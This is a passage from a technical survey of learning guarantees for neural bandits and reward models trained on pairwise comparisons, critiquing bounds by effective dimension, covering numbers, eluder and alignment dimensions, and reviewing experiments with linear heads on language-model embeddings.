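Deb and colleagues show that the bound for Neural Thompson Sampling is at least of order Kn^(3/2)·λ₀/(2 + λ₀) for any reward, where λ₀ is the smallest eigenvalue of H. With λ₀ = 0.1, that is 190,000 in the same example. λ₀ does not shrink quickly when the inputs are nearly at right angles to each other, as random inputs with many coordinates are.

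Deb and colleagues present these results as regret of order n, but their proofs concern only the formulas for the upper bounds, and an algorithm can perform well even when its upper bound is large. In the coin-toss example, however, every algorithm performs badly. If all candidates are new in every round, the learner can't use earlier ratings to predict which is best. On average, it earns 1/2 per round while the best of four candidates earns 15/16, so the learner loses about 0.44 per round.

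The same example conflicts with the alternative Deb and colleagues propose. They claim a regret of order √(Kn), up to logarithms, for any bounded reward, with no effective dimension in the bound. The average loss would then go to zero, which is impossible with coin-toss rewards, even if the inputs are at right angles to each other and λ₀ stays constant. The error appears to be in the claim that each round's loss rises quickly in every direction from a single minimum. One rating constrains the network's output at only one input, and the small random perturbation they add gives the other directions a curvature of order only 1/√m.

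They also tested their two algorithms on six classification datasets, repeatedly showing more examples from the class with the lowest accuracy. One algorithm had lower regret than every baseline on all six. Since they ran these tests without the perturbation, the results support their way of exploring but not the theorem.

### How fast the error falls for ReLU networks

Coin-toss rewards have no structure for a network to learn. Even when the reward fits the neural tangent kernel and S stays bounded, the bound depends on how quickly the log-determinant grows. For ReLU networks with inputs on the unit sphere in q dimensions, Salgia and colleagues report that the best known upper bound on the information gain Γ is of order n^((q−1)/q), up to logarithms. They credit this result to Kassraie and Krause (2022) and others.

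This exponent agrees with the sharp Matérn rate for Gaussian processes. Salgia and colleagues note that the ReLU kernel corresponds to a Matérn kernel with ν = 1/2. The ReLU kernel is this rough because it has a kink where the two inputs coincide. The surface of the sphere has q − 1 dimensions, so we replace q with q − 1 in the Matérn exponent q/(2ν + q) and set ν = 1/2, which gives (q − 1)/q.

NeuralUCB guarantees a total loss of order Γ√n, so its bound on the average loss per round does not shrink for any q ≥ 2. Kassraie and Krause obtained a bound of order √(Γn) with an algorithm that separates its labels into batches, as Valko and colleagues did for kernels. With the √(Γn) bound, the average loss falls as n^(−1/(2q)).

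| Input dimension q | Γ/√n | √(Γ/n) | Data needed to halve √(Γ/n), ReLU | Data needed, squared ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | constant | n^(−1/4) | 16 times | 6 times |
| 5 | n^(3/10) | n^(−1/10) | 1,024 times | 25 times |
| 10 | n^(2/5) | n^(−1/20) | 1 million times | 256 times |
| 32 | n^(15/32) | n^(−1/64) | 2 × 10¹⁹ times | 7 million times |

The last column uses a result by Salgia and colleagues for units that compute max(0, t)^s. The regret is of order n^((2q+2s−3)/(2q+4s−4)), which gives the ReLU rate for s = 1 and approaches √n as s grows. The faster rates require the stronger assumption that the true reward is smooth enough to fit the smoother kernel.

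Algorithms with the √(Γn) guarantee tend to explore too much in practice. Salgia and colleagues designed one that also uses lower confidence bounds to limit exploration, and they report that it had lower regret than NeuralUCB, Neural Thompson Sampling and Kassraie and Krause's method.

### Data that occupy few directions

One defence of these bounds is that the log-determinant depends on the inputs that actually occur. If the network's gradients at those inputs lie mostly in a few directions, D grows only logarithmically with n, and both the worst case and the rates for a full sphere are too pessimistic.

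With ReLU networks, Γ grows logarithmically only if the gradients themselves are concentrated or the same inputs recur. It is not enough for the inputs to lie on a low-dimensional surface. On a smooth surface with s dimensions, the grid argument for Matérn kernels suggests that Γ grows as n^(s/(s+1)). For a two-dimensional surface, √(Γ/n) then falls as n^(−1/6), so halving it takes 64 times as much data, while Γ/√n still grows.

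Bae and Lee varied the effective dimension by reusing inputs. They ran 2,000 rounds with five candidates each, using 10, 50 or 10,000 distinct feature vectors. Their second algorithm performed best in all three settings. If λ = 1 and the scaled gradients have length at most 1, D as they define it is at most 55 with 10 vectors and 197 with 50. With 10,000 vectors, it is at most 814 because the network has 420 weights. Since √n is about 45, D/√n could exceed 1 even with 10 vectors. The theorem also requires H to be nonsingular, which fails when inputs recur, but the argument should still work if each distinct input is counted once.

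A team can calculate D for its own comparisons from the gradients at the starting weights, without any labels. For 10,000 comparisons, D must be below 100 for D/√n to be less than 1, even before accounting for constants, κ and the norm term. If λ = 1 and the gradient differences have length 1, D is about 100 when their variance is spread equally across about 15 directions.

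## Neural networks that learn their own features

The effective dimension of a very wide network is that of a fixed kernel, which its random starting weights define. Networks of ordinary width change their features as they train, so they can need far less data than a method that uses the starting kernel. Suppose inputs lie on the unit sphere in 100 dimensions and the reward is a cubic pattern along one unknown direction. The starting kernel treats all directions alike, so it gives the same weight to each of the 171,600 independent cubic patterns, and a method that uses it has to estimate a coefficient for every one. A network that can turn its units towards the right direction has to learn only that direction, which takes about 100 numbers to describe, and the shape of the reward curve along it.

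Theorists have tried replacing the effective dimension with a count of all the functions a network can represent, an assumption about the structure of the true reward, or a measure of how often the learner's prediction for a new input can still be far off.

### Counting the functions a network can represent

A cover of radius ε is a finite list of functions such that every function in the class is within ε of one on the list at every input. The covering number N is the size of the smallest such list. For a linear reward with d features, log N is about d·log(1/ε), so log N plays the role of d. For a ReLU network with p weights and D layers, log N is at most of order pD, up to logarithmic factors. This bound accounts for every setting of the weights, so it holds however far training moves them.

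*Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (Luo, Ge and colleagues, 2025) uses covering numbers to bound the error of a deep reward model. A prompt consists of q numbers between 0 and 1, and each of a fixed set of responses has its own reward function of the prompt. These functions have smoothness s (roughly, s bounded derivatives). The compared pairs must also link all the responses, directly or through other responses, and none of the linking pairs can be compared too rarely.

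The network's error has two parts. With n comparisons, random labels contribute about √(pD/n) to the squared error, which is D/√n for a network of fixed width. The network's limited ability to represent the reward contributes about D^(−2s/q). Greater depth raises the first part and lowers the second. They balance when D is of order n^(q/(2q+4s)), and the squared error is then of order

n^(−s/(q+2s)), up to logarithms.

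The depth therefore grows almost as fast as √n when q is much larger than s. The width does not depend on n but is proportional to q^(s+1) when s is a whole number.

For q = 10, s = 2 and 16,384 comparisons, the theorem prescribes a width of about a million and 48,000 layers, or about 5 × 10¹⁶ weights. The rate itself is 0.25, but the theorem's explicit factors multiply it by more than 7 million. Luo and colleagues ran experiments with the same q and number of comparisons, a sinusoidal reward, widths from 4 to 4,096 and depths from 3 to 13. As the networks grew, regret fell and then rose again, and a broad range of sizes came close to the lowest regret. These results are consistent with a balance between two errors, but the networks were far smaller than the theorem prescribes.

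### A faster rate for the same smoothness

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, prove a rate with twice the exponent. They assume a known embedding that turns each prompt and response into q numbers, and train a ReLU network on top of it. Their error measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and predicted choice probabilities, capped so that a predicted probability near zero cannot make it infinite. If reward gaps are bounded, it is of order

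n^(−2s/(q+2s)), up to logarithms.

Without that bound, the exponent can fall to s/(q+s), because extreme probabilities are hard to estimate.

The difference comes from the proofs. The proof by Luo and colleagues requires the average loss on the data to be close to the expected loss for every network at once. But a fit only has to separate the true reward from its competitors, and when a competitor is nearly right, the difference between its loss and the true reward's loss has little noise. Sun and colleagues use this to obtain a bound that scales with the complexity divided by n, instead of the square root of that ratio. Their proof also uses the fact that a small error in representing the reward raises the expected loss only in proportion to the square of that error.

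| Input dimension q, with s = 2 | Squared error, Luo and colleagues | Data needed to halve the root mean square error | Squared error, Sun and colleagues | Data needed to halve the root mean square error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | n^(−1/3) | 64 times | n^(−2/3) | 8 times |
| 10 | n^(−1/7) | 16,384 times | n^(−2/7) | 128 times |
| 32 | n^(−1/18) | 69 billion times | n^(−1/9) | 262,000 times |

The network in the faster theorem is also much smaller. For q = 10, s = 2 and 16,384 comparisons, it has about 10,000 nonzero weights, ignoring constants. The weights have to be sparse and no larger than 1, and training has to come close to the global minimum of the loss. Neither paper shows that gradient descent can do this. The bound also contains a factor of log³n once the depth grows as log n, and n^(−2/7)·log³n falls below 1 only when n exceeds about 4 × 10¹⁶.

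Sun and colleagues score both responses with the same network, so the exponent contains q, the number of values that describe one response, rather than the 2q that describe a pair. To convert their bound into an error in the reward gap, they divide by the slope of the logistic function. The resulting factor is 5.7 for equally good responses and 25 for a gap of 5, so the error bound is again larger when the gap is large.

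Even the faster rate only matches that of a kernel. The root mean square error falls as n^(−s/(q+2s)), and √(Γ/n) falls at the same rate for a Matérn kernel with ν = s. If all we know about a reward is that it is smooth, learning features does not improve the exponent. Networks can do better only when the reward has some structure that a fixed kernel cannot use.

### Clear preferences

An error smaller than the best response's lead costs no reward. Luo and colleagues describe how common large leads are with a parameter α between 0 and 1. They assume that the best response beats any given rival with probability below 1/2 + t on at most a share of order t^(α/(1−α)) of prompts. For example, α is 1/2 if there are two responses and the better one's chance of winning is spread evenly between 1/2 and 1. If E is the mean squared error of the reward, their regret bound is of order

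E^(1/(3−2α)).

The exponent is 1/3 without the condition, 1/2 at α = 1/2, and close to 1 when nearly every prompt has a clear winner.

These exponents can be improved. The loss is at most the error in the predicted gap, so regret is at most of order √E for any reward. The condition therefore gives a better bound only when α is above 1/2.

A small change to the proof removes this weakness. The model chooses wrongly only when its error exceeds the best response's lead, so we can split the wrong choices into those where the lead is below a threshold t and those where the error is above t. Cauchy–Schwarz bounds the first group's contribution to the regret by √E times the square root of the share of such prompts, and the second group contributes at most E/t. Choosing t to balance the two gives a regret of order E^(1/(2−α)), which is √E at α = 0 and E^(2/3) at α = 1/2. This argument also covers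 three or more responses, where the printed proof omits the possibility that the model may choose something much worse than the runner-up.

When the best response leads by a large margin, it is easier to choose but harder to score accurately. This loss of accuracy enters the bound on E through the curvature constant κ, so the exponent doesn't reflect it.

Luo and colleagues also tested unclear labels. They replaced the true choice probability with a random value between 0.4 and 0.6 in up to 80 percent of the training comparisons, and regret on clean test data rose with the share replaced. This supports careful labelling, but it isn't evidence for the exponent, because the replacement makes the labels disagree with the true reward, while the condition concerns how far apart the true rewards are.

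### A reward with one hidden direction

*How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues, 2026) studies a reward whose structure a fixed kernel misses. The input x represents a prompt and response together and has q independent standard normal coordinates. The reward is f(θ*·x), where θ* is an unknown unit vector and f is a polynomial that is bounded above. The learner trains a network with one hidden layer in two stages, using numerical rewards y with bounded noise rather than comparisons.

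In the first stage, the output weights stay fixed and each hidden unit adjusts its direction w by gradient descent, using every sample once. A random direction in q dimensions has an inner product with θ* of only about 1/√q. Apart from a constant, f is a weighted sum of the Hermite polynomials u, u² − 1, u³ − 3u and so on, which are uncorrelated with one another for normal u. Higuchi and colleagues call the lowest degree in this sum, k, the information exponent. The data pull w towards θ* with a strength proportional to (w·θ*)^(k−1), which is about q^(−(k−1)/2) at the start. The pull adds up in proportion to the number of samples and the noise only in proportion to its square root, so the pull exceeds the noise after about q^(k−1) samples.

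Take f(u) = −(u⁴ − 6u² + 3), which is minus the Hermite polynomial of degree four. Here k = 4, so with q = 100 the first stage would need about a million samples, ignoring constants. The remedy is to weight each sample by e^(y/β₁), where β₁ is a temperature. The gradient then contains

y·e^(y/β₁) = y + y²/β₁ + y³/(2β₁²) + …

instead of y. The square of f has a component along u² − 1, so the lowest degree drops from four to two, and about 100·β₁² samples are enough.

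The lowest degree that any transformation of the reward can reach is the generative exponent. Theorem 4.3 says that a constant fraction of the units acquire a substantial alignment with θ* after about

β₁^(2(I−1)) · q^(max(p−1, 1))

samples, up to logarithms, where p is the generative exponent and I is the lowest power of f that attains it. For the rewards in this paper, p is always 1 or 2. Since f falls without limit in both directions, a transformation that picks out only very low rewards selects inputs with large |u|, and these have u² − 1 above zero. The number of samples is therefore of order q for every allowed f, as for a linear reward. Bringing the alignment up to 1 − ε takes about β₁^(2(I−1))·q/ε² samples.

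The temperature β₁ must not be too high, because the useful signal shrinks as β₁^(−(I−1)). If it is too low, a few high-reward samples dominate before the units have aligned with the direction. Higuchi and colleagues prove that a constant β₁ is enough, whereas earlier work required it to grow with log q.

In the second stage, the directions stay fixed and the learner fits the output weights by penalised least squares on m new samples. It again weights each sample by an exponentiated reward, now at the temperature β₂ of the final policy. The weights concentrate the fit on inputs that this policy will produce, which addresses the coverage problem of a fit to the reference policy. If f is quadratic near its highest points, the part of the policy's loss that comes from learning is of order

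β₂^(−1.75)·(1/N + ε) + β₂^(−1.375)·m^(−1/4)

for N hidden units, times a coverage factor. At β₂ = 0.1 the two powers of β₂ are 56 and 24. Halving the second term takes 16 times as many samples, a slower rate than the usual 1/√m for known features. The constants also depend on the directions that the units found, so they may change with N.

The bound is much worse when the weights are based on an imperfect reward model, because β₂^(−1−h/2) replaces β₂^(−1.75), where h is the number of dimensions that θ* and the units' directions span. For h = 10 and β₂ = 0.1, the new factor is a million. Higuchi and colleagues see this as one statistical cause of overoptimisation, since the fit gives more weight to inputs that the first model overrated.

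Higuchi and colleagues do not analyse comparisons, so it is unclear how much of this carries over. The first stage relies on transforming numerical rewards, but transforming a label with only two values does not help, because every function of such a label is linear. However, under the Bradley-Terry model, the chance that a response beats a random rival is already a nonlinear function of its reward. In the quartic example, this function has a component along u² − 1, so comparisons might reveal the direction without any weighting.

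### The eluder dimension

Covering numbers describe fixed data, but analyzing a learner that chooses its own comparisons also requires a measure of how much earlier answers reveal about a new input. Russo and Van Roy introduced the eluder dimension for this purpose in 2013. An input z depends on earlier inputs at level ε if any two functions in the class whose squared differences on those inputs sum to at most ε² also differ by at most ε at z. The eluder dimension at level ε is the length of the longest sequence in which, for some single level ε′ ≥ ε, no input depends on the ones before it.

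For linear rewards with d features, the eluder dimension is of order d·log(1/ε), because each surprising input reduces the remaining uncertainty in d directions. With direct ratings, regret over n rounds is of order √(n · eluder dimension · log N). For a linear reward, the eluder dimension and log N are both about d, so regret is about d√n.

For ReLU networks, the eluder dimension can be exponential in q, even with a single unit. One example is the class of rewards 2·max(0, w·x − 1/2), where w and x have length 1. The reward is 1 at x = w and 0 at every x that is 60 degrees or more from w. Suppose the learner sees the rewards of several directions, one at a time, that are all at least 60 degrees apart. If every reward so far has been 0, the next direction could still have reward 1, so it does not depend on the earlier ones. In q dimensions there are at least 2·(2/√3)^(q−1) such directions,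 which is more than 3 million for q = 100. With the same q, the class has only 100 unknown weights, and its log N is about 100·log(1/ε).

This difficulty is real and not a flaw in the measure. A random guess is within 60 degrees of w less than once in 3 million tries, so any learner may search for a very long time before it sees a reward above zero. Bounds on average error do not capture this difficulty, because a model that predicts zero everywhere has a root mean square error below 0.0006 on random inputs but does not help the learner find the best response.

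### Comparisons and direct rewards

The eluder dimension measures squared differences in reward. This suits ratings with constant noise but not Bradley-Terry labels, which carry less information about large gaps. Ben Yahmed and colleagues cite a result by Bakhtiari and colleagues (2025) that, with Bradley-Terry labels, any version of the dimension that applies to the whole function class must grow with κ. Bakhtiari and colleagues restricted the dimension to functions close to the truth, but the regret before the learner reaches those functions can grow in proportion to n.

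The "locally sensitive" version avoids this by measuring everything from the true reward. Let h* be the true gap function and h a candidate. A pair z is independent of earlier pairs if some h satisfies both of these conditions:

- its expected logistic loss on the earlier pairs, added up, exceeds that of h* by at most ε²;
- σ′(h*(z))·(h*(z) − h(z))² is above ε².

So h has to be hard to tell from the truth on the labels so far, yet wrong at z by an amount that a label there could reveal. Writing d_σ for the resulting dimension, they prove that regret is of order

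2√(n · d_σ · log N) + κ · d_σ² · log N,

up to logarithms. The 2 comes from the slope of the logistic function at a gap of zero, where a successful learner's comparisons end up.

For linear rewards, d_σ and log N are both of order d, which gives the bound 2d√n + κd³ discussed earlier for comparisons chosen by the learner. For kernels, the paper shows that d_σ is at most of order Γ and assumes that log N is of the same order, which gives a regret bound of order 2Γ√n + κΓ³.

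However, the second term, which contains κ, can be larger than the first. For a Matérn kernel with ν = 5/2 and two input dimensions, Γ grows as n^(2/7). The average loss from the first term then falls as n^(−3/14), but the loss from the second falls only as n^(−1/7), so the second term eventually dominates. With five input dimensions, the loss from the second term grows with n. Even these rates are optimistic, because the theorem evaluates d_σ and log N at resolutions that become finer with n, which makes both larger for Matérn kernels. With the squared exponential kernel, Γ grows only as a power of log n, so the second term becomes negligible.

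Ben Yahmed and colleagues conclude that learning from comparisons is as statistically efficient as learning from direct rewards. The evidence is strongest for linear rewards, where the first term matches the known lower bound of order d√n. When two responses have equal rewards, a comparison label carries as much information about the gap between their rewards as a numerical measurement of that gap with a standard deviation of 2. Comparisons of responses with similar rewards are therefore as informative as ratings, up to a constant factor that depends on how noisy the ratings are.

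For general classes, the claim rests on the similarity between two upper bounds, but these contain different dimensions, and the paper shows that d_σ is free of κ only for linear and kernel rewards. The equivalence also holds only for large n. The first term exceeds the second when n is above κ²·d_σ³·log N/4, and d_σ may be exponential for a class like the single ReLU unit above.

In tests with nonlinear rewards, their method had lower regret than the two neural algorithms of Verma and colleagues on a cosine reward, and about the same regret as the method of Kayal and colleagues on the Ackley function. With the constants in the theorem, the method could not have ruled out any candidate reward in the 2,000 rounds of each test, even with linear rewards. The results therefore support the rule for choosing pairs but not the size of the bound. For general networks, no one has an efficient way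 to compute the uncertainty that the rule uses.

### The alignment dimension

Choosing a good response can be easier than learning the reward. In *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026) ask which classes of rewards make such a choice possible at all. In their setting, each response is either good or bad, and a reference policy produces a good one with probability at least γ. For each training prompt, the learner sees k responses from this policy, each with a noiseless label. It must then pick a good response from k new ones for a new prompt.

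The alignment dimension of a class of rewards is the largest number of response pairs for which, whichever response in each pair is named the winner, some reward in the class makes all the winners good and all the losers bad. Hanneke and colleagues prove that a class is learnable in this sense if and only if its alignment dimension is finite.

Their method learns to recognise the good response in a mixed pair, then plays all k responses against each other and picks the one with the most wins. If it judges every mixed pair correctly, a good response beats all the bad ones, while a bad response can beat only the other bad ones. So the winner is good. For a failure rate of ε and an alignment dimension of d, it needs k of about log(2/ε)/γ and a number of training prompts of order

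k²·d/ε, up to logarithms.

With γ = ε = 0.1 and d = 10, k is 30 and the formula gives 90,000 prompts, each with 30 labelled responses.

An example in the paper shows how this task differs from learning the reward. Each prompt has two responses, A and B. A is always good, while B may be good or bad independently on every prompt. No learner can predict whether B is good on a new prompt, but the alignment dimension is zero because A is never worse than B. The learner needs no data, since it can always choose A. If a fitted reward wrongly rated B as good on new prompts, A and B would tie, and breaking the ties in favor of B would give the wrong answer every time.

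If a response is good when θ·φ exceeds a threshold, the alignment dimension is at most the number of features, because the winner of each pair depends only on the sign of θ·z. If we call a response good when its reward is above zero, this bound also covers the ReLU example, whose alignment dimension is then at most 100, although its eluder dimension exceeds 3 million. The assumption about the reference policy removes the search that made the problem hard.

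So far the theory covers only binary rewards and noiseless labels. It establishes which classes are learnable, but not how much data the best method needs. The factor k² arises because the proof requires all k(k − 1)/2 comparisons between the new responses to be correct at once, and a better method might avoid this factor.

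## Linear reward heads on language-model features

Among practical reward models, a linear head on a frozen language model comes closest to the linear theory. Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 features, so d = 4,096. With 100,000 comparisons, d/√n is about 13, which is uninformative for rewards with a range of 1. √(d/n) is 0.20, but the proven bound, κ√(d/(4n)), is 0.51 when reward gaps stay within 1 and 15 when they reach 5.

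### Small heads on frozen embeddings

In 2024, Sun and colleagues published their convergence theorem for ReLU networks and trained small reward models on frozen embeddings from Gemma 2B, an open language model. Six language models generated responses to prompts from Anthropic's helpful and harmless datasets. The researchers used an existing reward model to simulate an annotator, with errors more likely when two responses had similar rewards. They trained on 5,000, 10,000, 20,000 or 40,000 labels and measured how much the reward rose when they used the fitted model to pick the best of 500 responses.

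Between 5,000 and 40,000 labels, √(d/n) falls by a factor of 2.8. The 12,000 runs by Sun and colleagues don't test this rate, because they measure the gain in reward rather than the error in the weights, and the paper plots that gain at the four sizes without fitting an exponent. Training a classifier to predict whether each response won its comparison, without seeing the rival, generally produced a larger gain than training a Bradley-Terry model, but the Bradley-Terry model did better when fewer than 10 percent of the labels were wrong.

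The classifier works because, among responses to the same prompt, a response with a higher reward is more likely to beat a randomly chosen alternative. This is enough to pick the best of 500 responses to a prompt. The relationship can fail across prompts, since a mediocre response often wins when the alternatives are weak.

Comparing answers to different prompts also produced better reward models, mainly when the answers to a single prompt were too alike, because annotators make fewer labelling mistakes when the reward gap is wider. However, the simulated annotator scored all prompts on one scale, and people may not have a common scale for a poem and a tax calculation.

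*Reviving The Classics*, a later paper on embeddings, relaxes the linear assumption. The reward may not be linear in the original embedding, so the paper assumes that it is linear in some intermediate features. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, came closer to the theory's setting by training linear heads on frozen Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct embeddings, using 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets. They tested every head on pairs from the UltraFeedback dataset, taking the order given by another reward model as correct.

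| Training data | Test accuracy | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 74.0% | 3.3 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 74.8% | 0.85 |
| SHP | 78.4% | 15.1 |
| UltraFeedback | 82.2% | 9.0 |

All four heads have the same d and n, so √(d/n) is 0.64 for each, yet their accuracies differ by 8 points. Connectivity measures coverage. It is the smallest ratio, over all differences between two candidate rewards, of the difference's variation in the training pairs to its variation among test responses. Pukdee and colleagues used a variant of this definition for the real datasets, so the values are best compared with each other. The two datasets with the lowest connectivity emphasise safety and gave the lowest accuracy on general instructions. SHP has the highest connectivity but not the highest accuracy, so coverage explains only part of the difference.

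### A learning curve for fully trained reward models

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) measured how the benefit of a reward model grows with the number of comparisons. They trained all the weights of Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. A reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied the labels and the true rewards. Each trained model then chose among up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. The researchers varied the number of responses and recorded the largest average gain in true reward.

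They fitted curves of the form a + b·f(n) to these peak gains. The fits below are for the smallest model with noiseless labels.

| f(n) | R² |
|---|---|
| √log n | 0.992 |
| log n | 0.990 |
| √n | 0.803 |
| n | 0.571 |

Across all model sizes, label types and selection methods, fits to √log n had an R² between 0.947 and 0.992. For the smallest model, the experiment cannot distinguish √log n from log n, which fits slightly better when the labels are noisy. Growth is slow in either case, and doubling √log n means raising n to the fourth power, for example from 600 comparisons to 130 billion.

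None of the four curves levels off, whereas the theory for known features predicts that the gain approaches a ceiling, with a shortfall of order 1/√n. Under that law, 79 percent of the improvement between 600 and 300,000 comparisons would come by 10,000, compared with 50 percent under √log n. If ten measurements, evenly spaced as in the experiment, lay exactly on the √log n curve, a + b/√n would fit them with an R² of only about 0.89. But a curve with a ceiling and a much smaller exponent, such as a − c·n^(−0.05), has almost the same shape as √log n over this range, so the data don't rule out a ceiling.

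Aouad and colleagues derive their law from a model in which every response has an independent, normally distributed reward with standard deviation s. A dataset of n comparisons involves at most 2n responses. If each of them suits a new prompt with probability p, the expected gain is at most

s·√(2 log(1 + 2pn)),

because the largest of N normal values grows as √(2 log N). In this model, comparisons reveal nothing about responses outside the dataset. In the experiment, though, the reward models had never seen the test prompts or their responses, so a literal reading predicts no gain at all. The gain must come from features that old and new responses share. Aouad and colleagues include this only through p, which they call a stylised measure of how well the data generalise. The measured curve is therefore better evidence for its own shape than for their explanation of it.

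The number of prompts in the experiment also grew with the number of comparisons. Each prompt contributed 300 pairs, so 600 comparisons covered two prompts and 300,000 covered a thousand. Part of the improvement may come from covering more prompts, and the curve could look different with one comparison per prompt.

*Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) fits power laws to the validation loss of a family of reward models called POLAR. The fits have an R² of about 0.99, but they relate loss to model size and to computing power, so they give no exponent for the number of comparisons.

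### Why accuracy is not reward error

Pairwise accuracy, the share of test pairs that a model orders correctly, does not depend on the scale of the reward. If the fitted weights are ten times the true weights, accuracy is perfect, but the data-weighted error is nine times the typical reward gap. This is harmless when a team picks the highest-scoring response. With a Kullback–Leibler penalty, the scaling error has the same effect as dividing the penalty coefficient β by ten, so the policy moves much further from the reference than intended.

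The linear heads above may have this problem. Their reported margins, the gaps between the rewards they assign, range from 8.8 to 11.3. Taken literally, a gap of 8.8 means people choose the worse response about once in 6,600 comparisons. A linear head can typically fit even random labels perfectly when n is below 2d, which is 8,192 here, and informative labels are easier to fit. Once a head fits every label, training on the logistic loss keeps increasing the size of the weights unless there is a penalty or a limit on training.

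Noisy labels also limit measured accuracy. When Aouad and colleagues drew labels from the Bradley-Terry model, 33.6 percent of them favoured the worse response, so a perfect reward model would agree with only 66.4 percent. An accuracy of 66 percent could therefore mean almost no error when measured against such labels, but it would mean a large error when measured against the true order.

To connect the two measures, Pukdee and colleagues use the fact that the order is right whenever the error in a gap is smaller than the gap. For any threshold k, this gives

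accuracy ≥ (share of pairs with a gap of at least k) − (mean squared error)/k².

Suppose the true gaps are normally distributed with standard deviation 1 and the root mean square error is 0.2. The best choice of k guarantees an accuracy of only 46 percent, which is worse than guessing. If the errors are also normal and independent of the gaps, the accuracy is

1 − arctan(error/standard deviation of the gaps)/π,

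or 94 percent. Run backwards, this formula turns the measured accuracies of 74.0 and 82.2 percent into errors of about 1.07 and 0.63 times the standard deviation of the gaps, apart from the overall scale. Even the best of the four heads may therefore misjudge a typical gap by more than half its size.

### The effective dimension of an embedding

We can't tell from accuracy or best-of-N gains how many of the 4,096 features matter. The earlier effective dimension of about 154 was calculated from hypothetical variances. Without a measured spectrum for the embedding and pairs in question, the effective dimension could be anywhere up to 4,096, so √(d/n) could be nearly right or a large overestimate. Measuring connectivity isn't enough to find the effective dimension, because for a linear reward connectivity depends on the weakest direction, while the effective dimension adds up all of them.

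A team can measure the spectrum before paying for labels, because the calculation uses only the feature differences of the pairs. An accurate measurement takes many more pairs than features. If all 4,096 directions had a true variance of 1, the eigenvalues from 10,000 pairs would range from about 0.13 to 2.7, which could look like a spectrum with a few dominant directions. With a million pairs, they would range from about 0.88 to 1.13. A language model can generate that many unlabeled pairs.

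### The part of the error that more data cannot remove

If the true reward is not a weighted sum of the features, no amount of data makes a linear head exact. Let θ° be the weights that minimise the expected logistic loss on the compared pairs, and let p again be the true probability that the annotator picks the first response. Within the length limit, the average of (p − σ(θ°·z))z is zero, since otherwise a small change to θ° would lower the loss. The gradient at θ° is then

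−(average of (y − p)z over the n pairs),

which is the same label noise as before. The rest of the fixed-data proof goes through with θ° in place of θ*, so

error ≤ κ√(d/(4n)) + floor.

The floor is the root mean square difference between the true reward gaps and θ°·z. Because the fitted weights scatter around θ° roughly evenly, the squares of the two parts approximately add up. Leaving out constants,

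error² ≈ d/n + floor².

With 64 features and a floor of 0.1, the statistical error equals the floor at n = 64/0.01 = 6,400 comparisons. Beyond that it is smaller than the floor, and quadrupling the data to 25,600 comparisons lowers the total error only from 0.14 to 0.11. Under the proven bound, the two are equal at about 41,000 comparisons if gaps stay within 1.

More features can lower the floor but raise the statistical error. The table compares this head with one that uses 4,096 features and has no floor.

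| Comparisons | 64 features, statistical part | 64 features, total | 4,096 features, total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 2.02 |
| 6,400 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.80 |
| 100,000 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.06 |

The larger head becomes better only after about 403,000 comparisons, even though its features describe the reward perfectly. If its features had a low effective dimension, a penalty on the weights would reduce the number of comparisons needed.

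In practice the floor is hard to measure directly, because the loss on new pairs stops falling at a level that includes both the floor and the randomness of the labels. Asking several people about the same pair gives an estimate of p, which helps separate the two. The floor also depends on the pairs, and it can be much higher for responses unlike those that were compared.

### When no reward explains the choices

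The argument above assumes that some reward function generates the labels. Pukdee and colleagues drop this assumption and show that the logistic loss equals a constant plus a multiple of the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and predicted choice probabilities, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. With enough data, the fit approaches the Bradley-Terry model with the smallest average divergence, which can change with the choice of pairs.

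For example, suppose people prefer a to b, b to c and c to a, each with probability 0.7. If annotators compare all three pairs equally often, the best fit gives all three the same reward and predicts 0.5 for every pair. If they compare only a with b and b with c, the fit reproduces both probabilities and puts the reward of a above that of c by 1.69. It then predicts that people choose a over c 84 percent of the time, but they actually do so 30 percent of the time. More labels on the same two pairs reduce the fit's estimated uncertainty without correcting this error.

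A model that allows any pattern of choices needs a separate probability for each pair of items. Fang and colleagues point out that this takes m(m − 1)/2 free parameters for m items, while the Bradley-Terry model has m − 1. For 64 items, that is 2,016 parameters instead of 63. Researchers who drop the assumption therefore usually replace it with some other structure.

Pukdee and colleagues also show that if the preferred and rejected responses to a prompt are independent draws from distributions p₊ and p₋, the Bradley-Terry model holds exactly with reward log(p₊/p₋). Developers who create the pairs themselves can meet this condition by using one generator for good responses and another for bad ones. If they instead make the preferred response by editing the rejected one, the two are not independent and the model may fail.

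To demonstrate the failure experimentally, they used 16 items as both prompts and responses and generated the true reward with a small neural network. They then altered the choice probabilities so that no reward could reproduce them, while keeping the closest Bradley-Terry reward the same. The next table gives the root mean square error of the reward and the mean absolute error of the predicted probabilities, averaged over five runs.

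| Comparisons | Reward error, model holds | Reward error, model fails | Probability error, model holds | Probability error, model fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.242 | 0.253 | 0.069 | 0.102 |
| 2,048 | 0.191 | 0.210 | 0.054 | 0.092 |
| 32,768 | 0.102 | 0.103 | 0.029 | 0.072 |
| 131,072 | 0.098 | 0.073 | 0.028 | 0.066 |

The experiment's design ensures that the reward error falls in both cases. The probability error stays much larger when the model fails, but it is still falling at the largest sample, so its floor is below 0.066.

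The reward error falls more slowly than 1/√n. It roughly halves from 2,048 to 32,768 comparisons, while a 1/√n rate would cut it to a quarter. If the model holds, fitting the 240 free reward gaps separately, without a network, would give an error of about 0.06 at 131,072 comparisons. The network's error of 0.098 therefore probably includes some error from training. The theorems exclude training error because they assume the loss is minimized exactly.

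### Annotators who disagree

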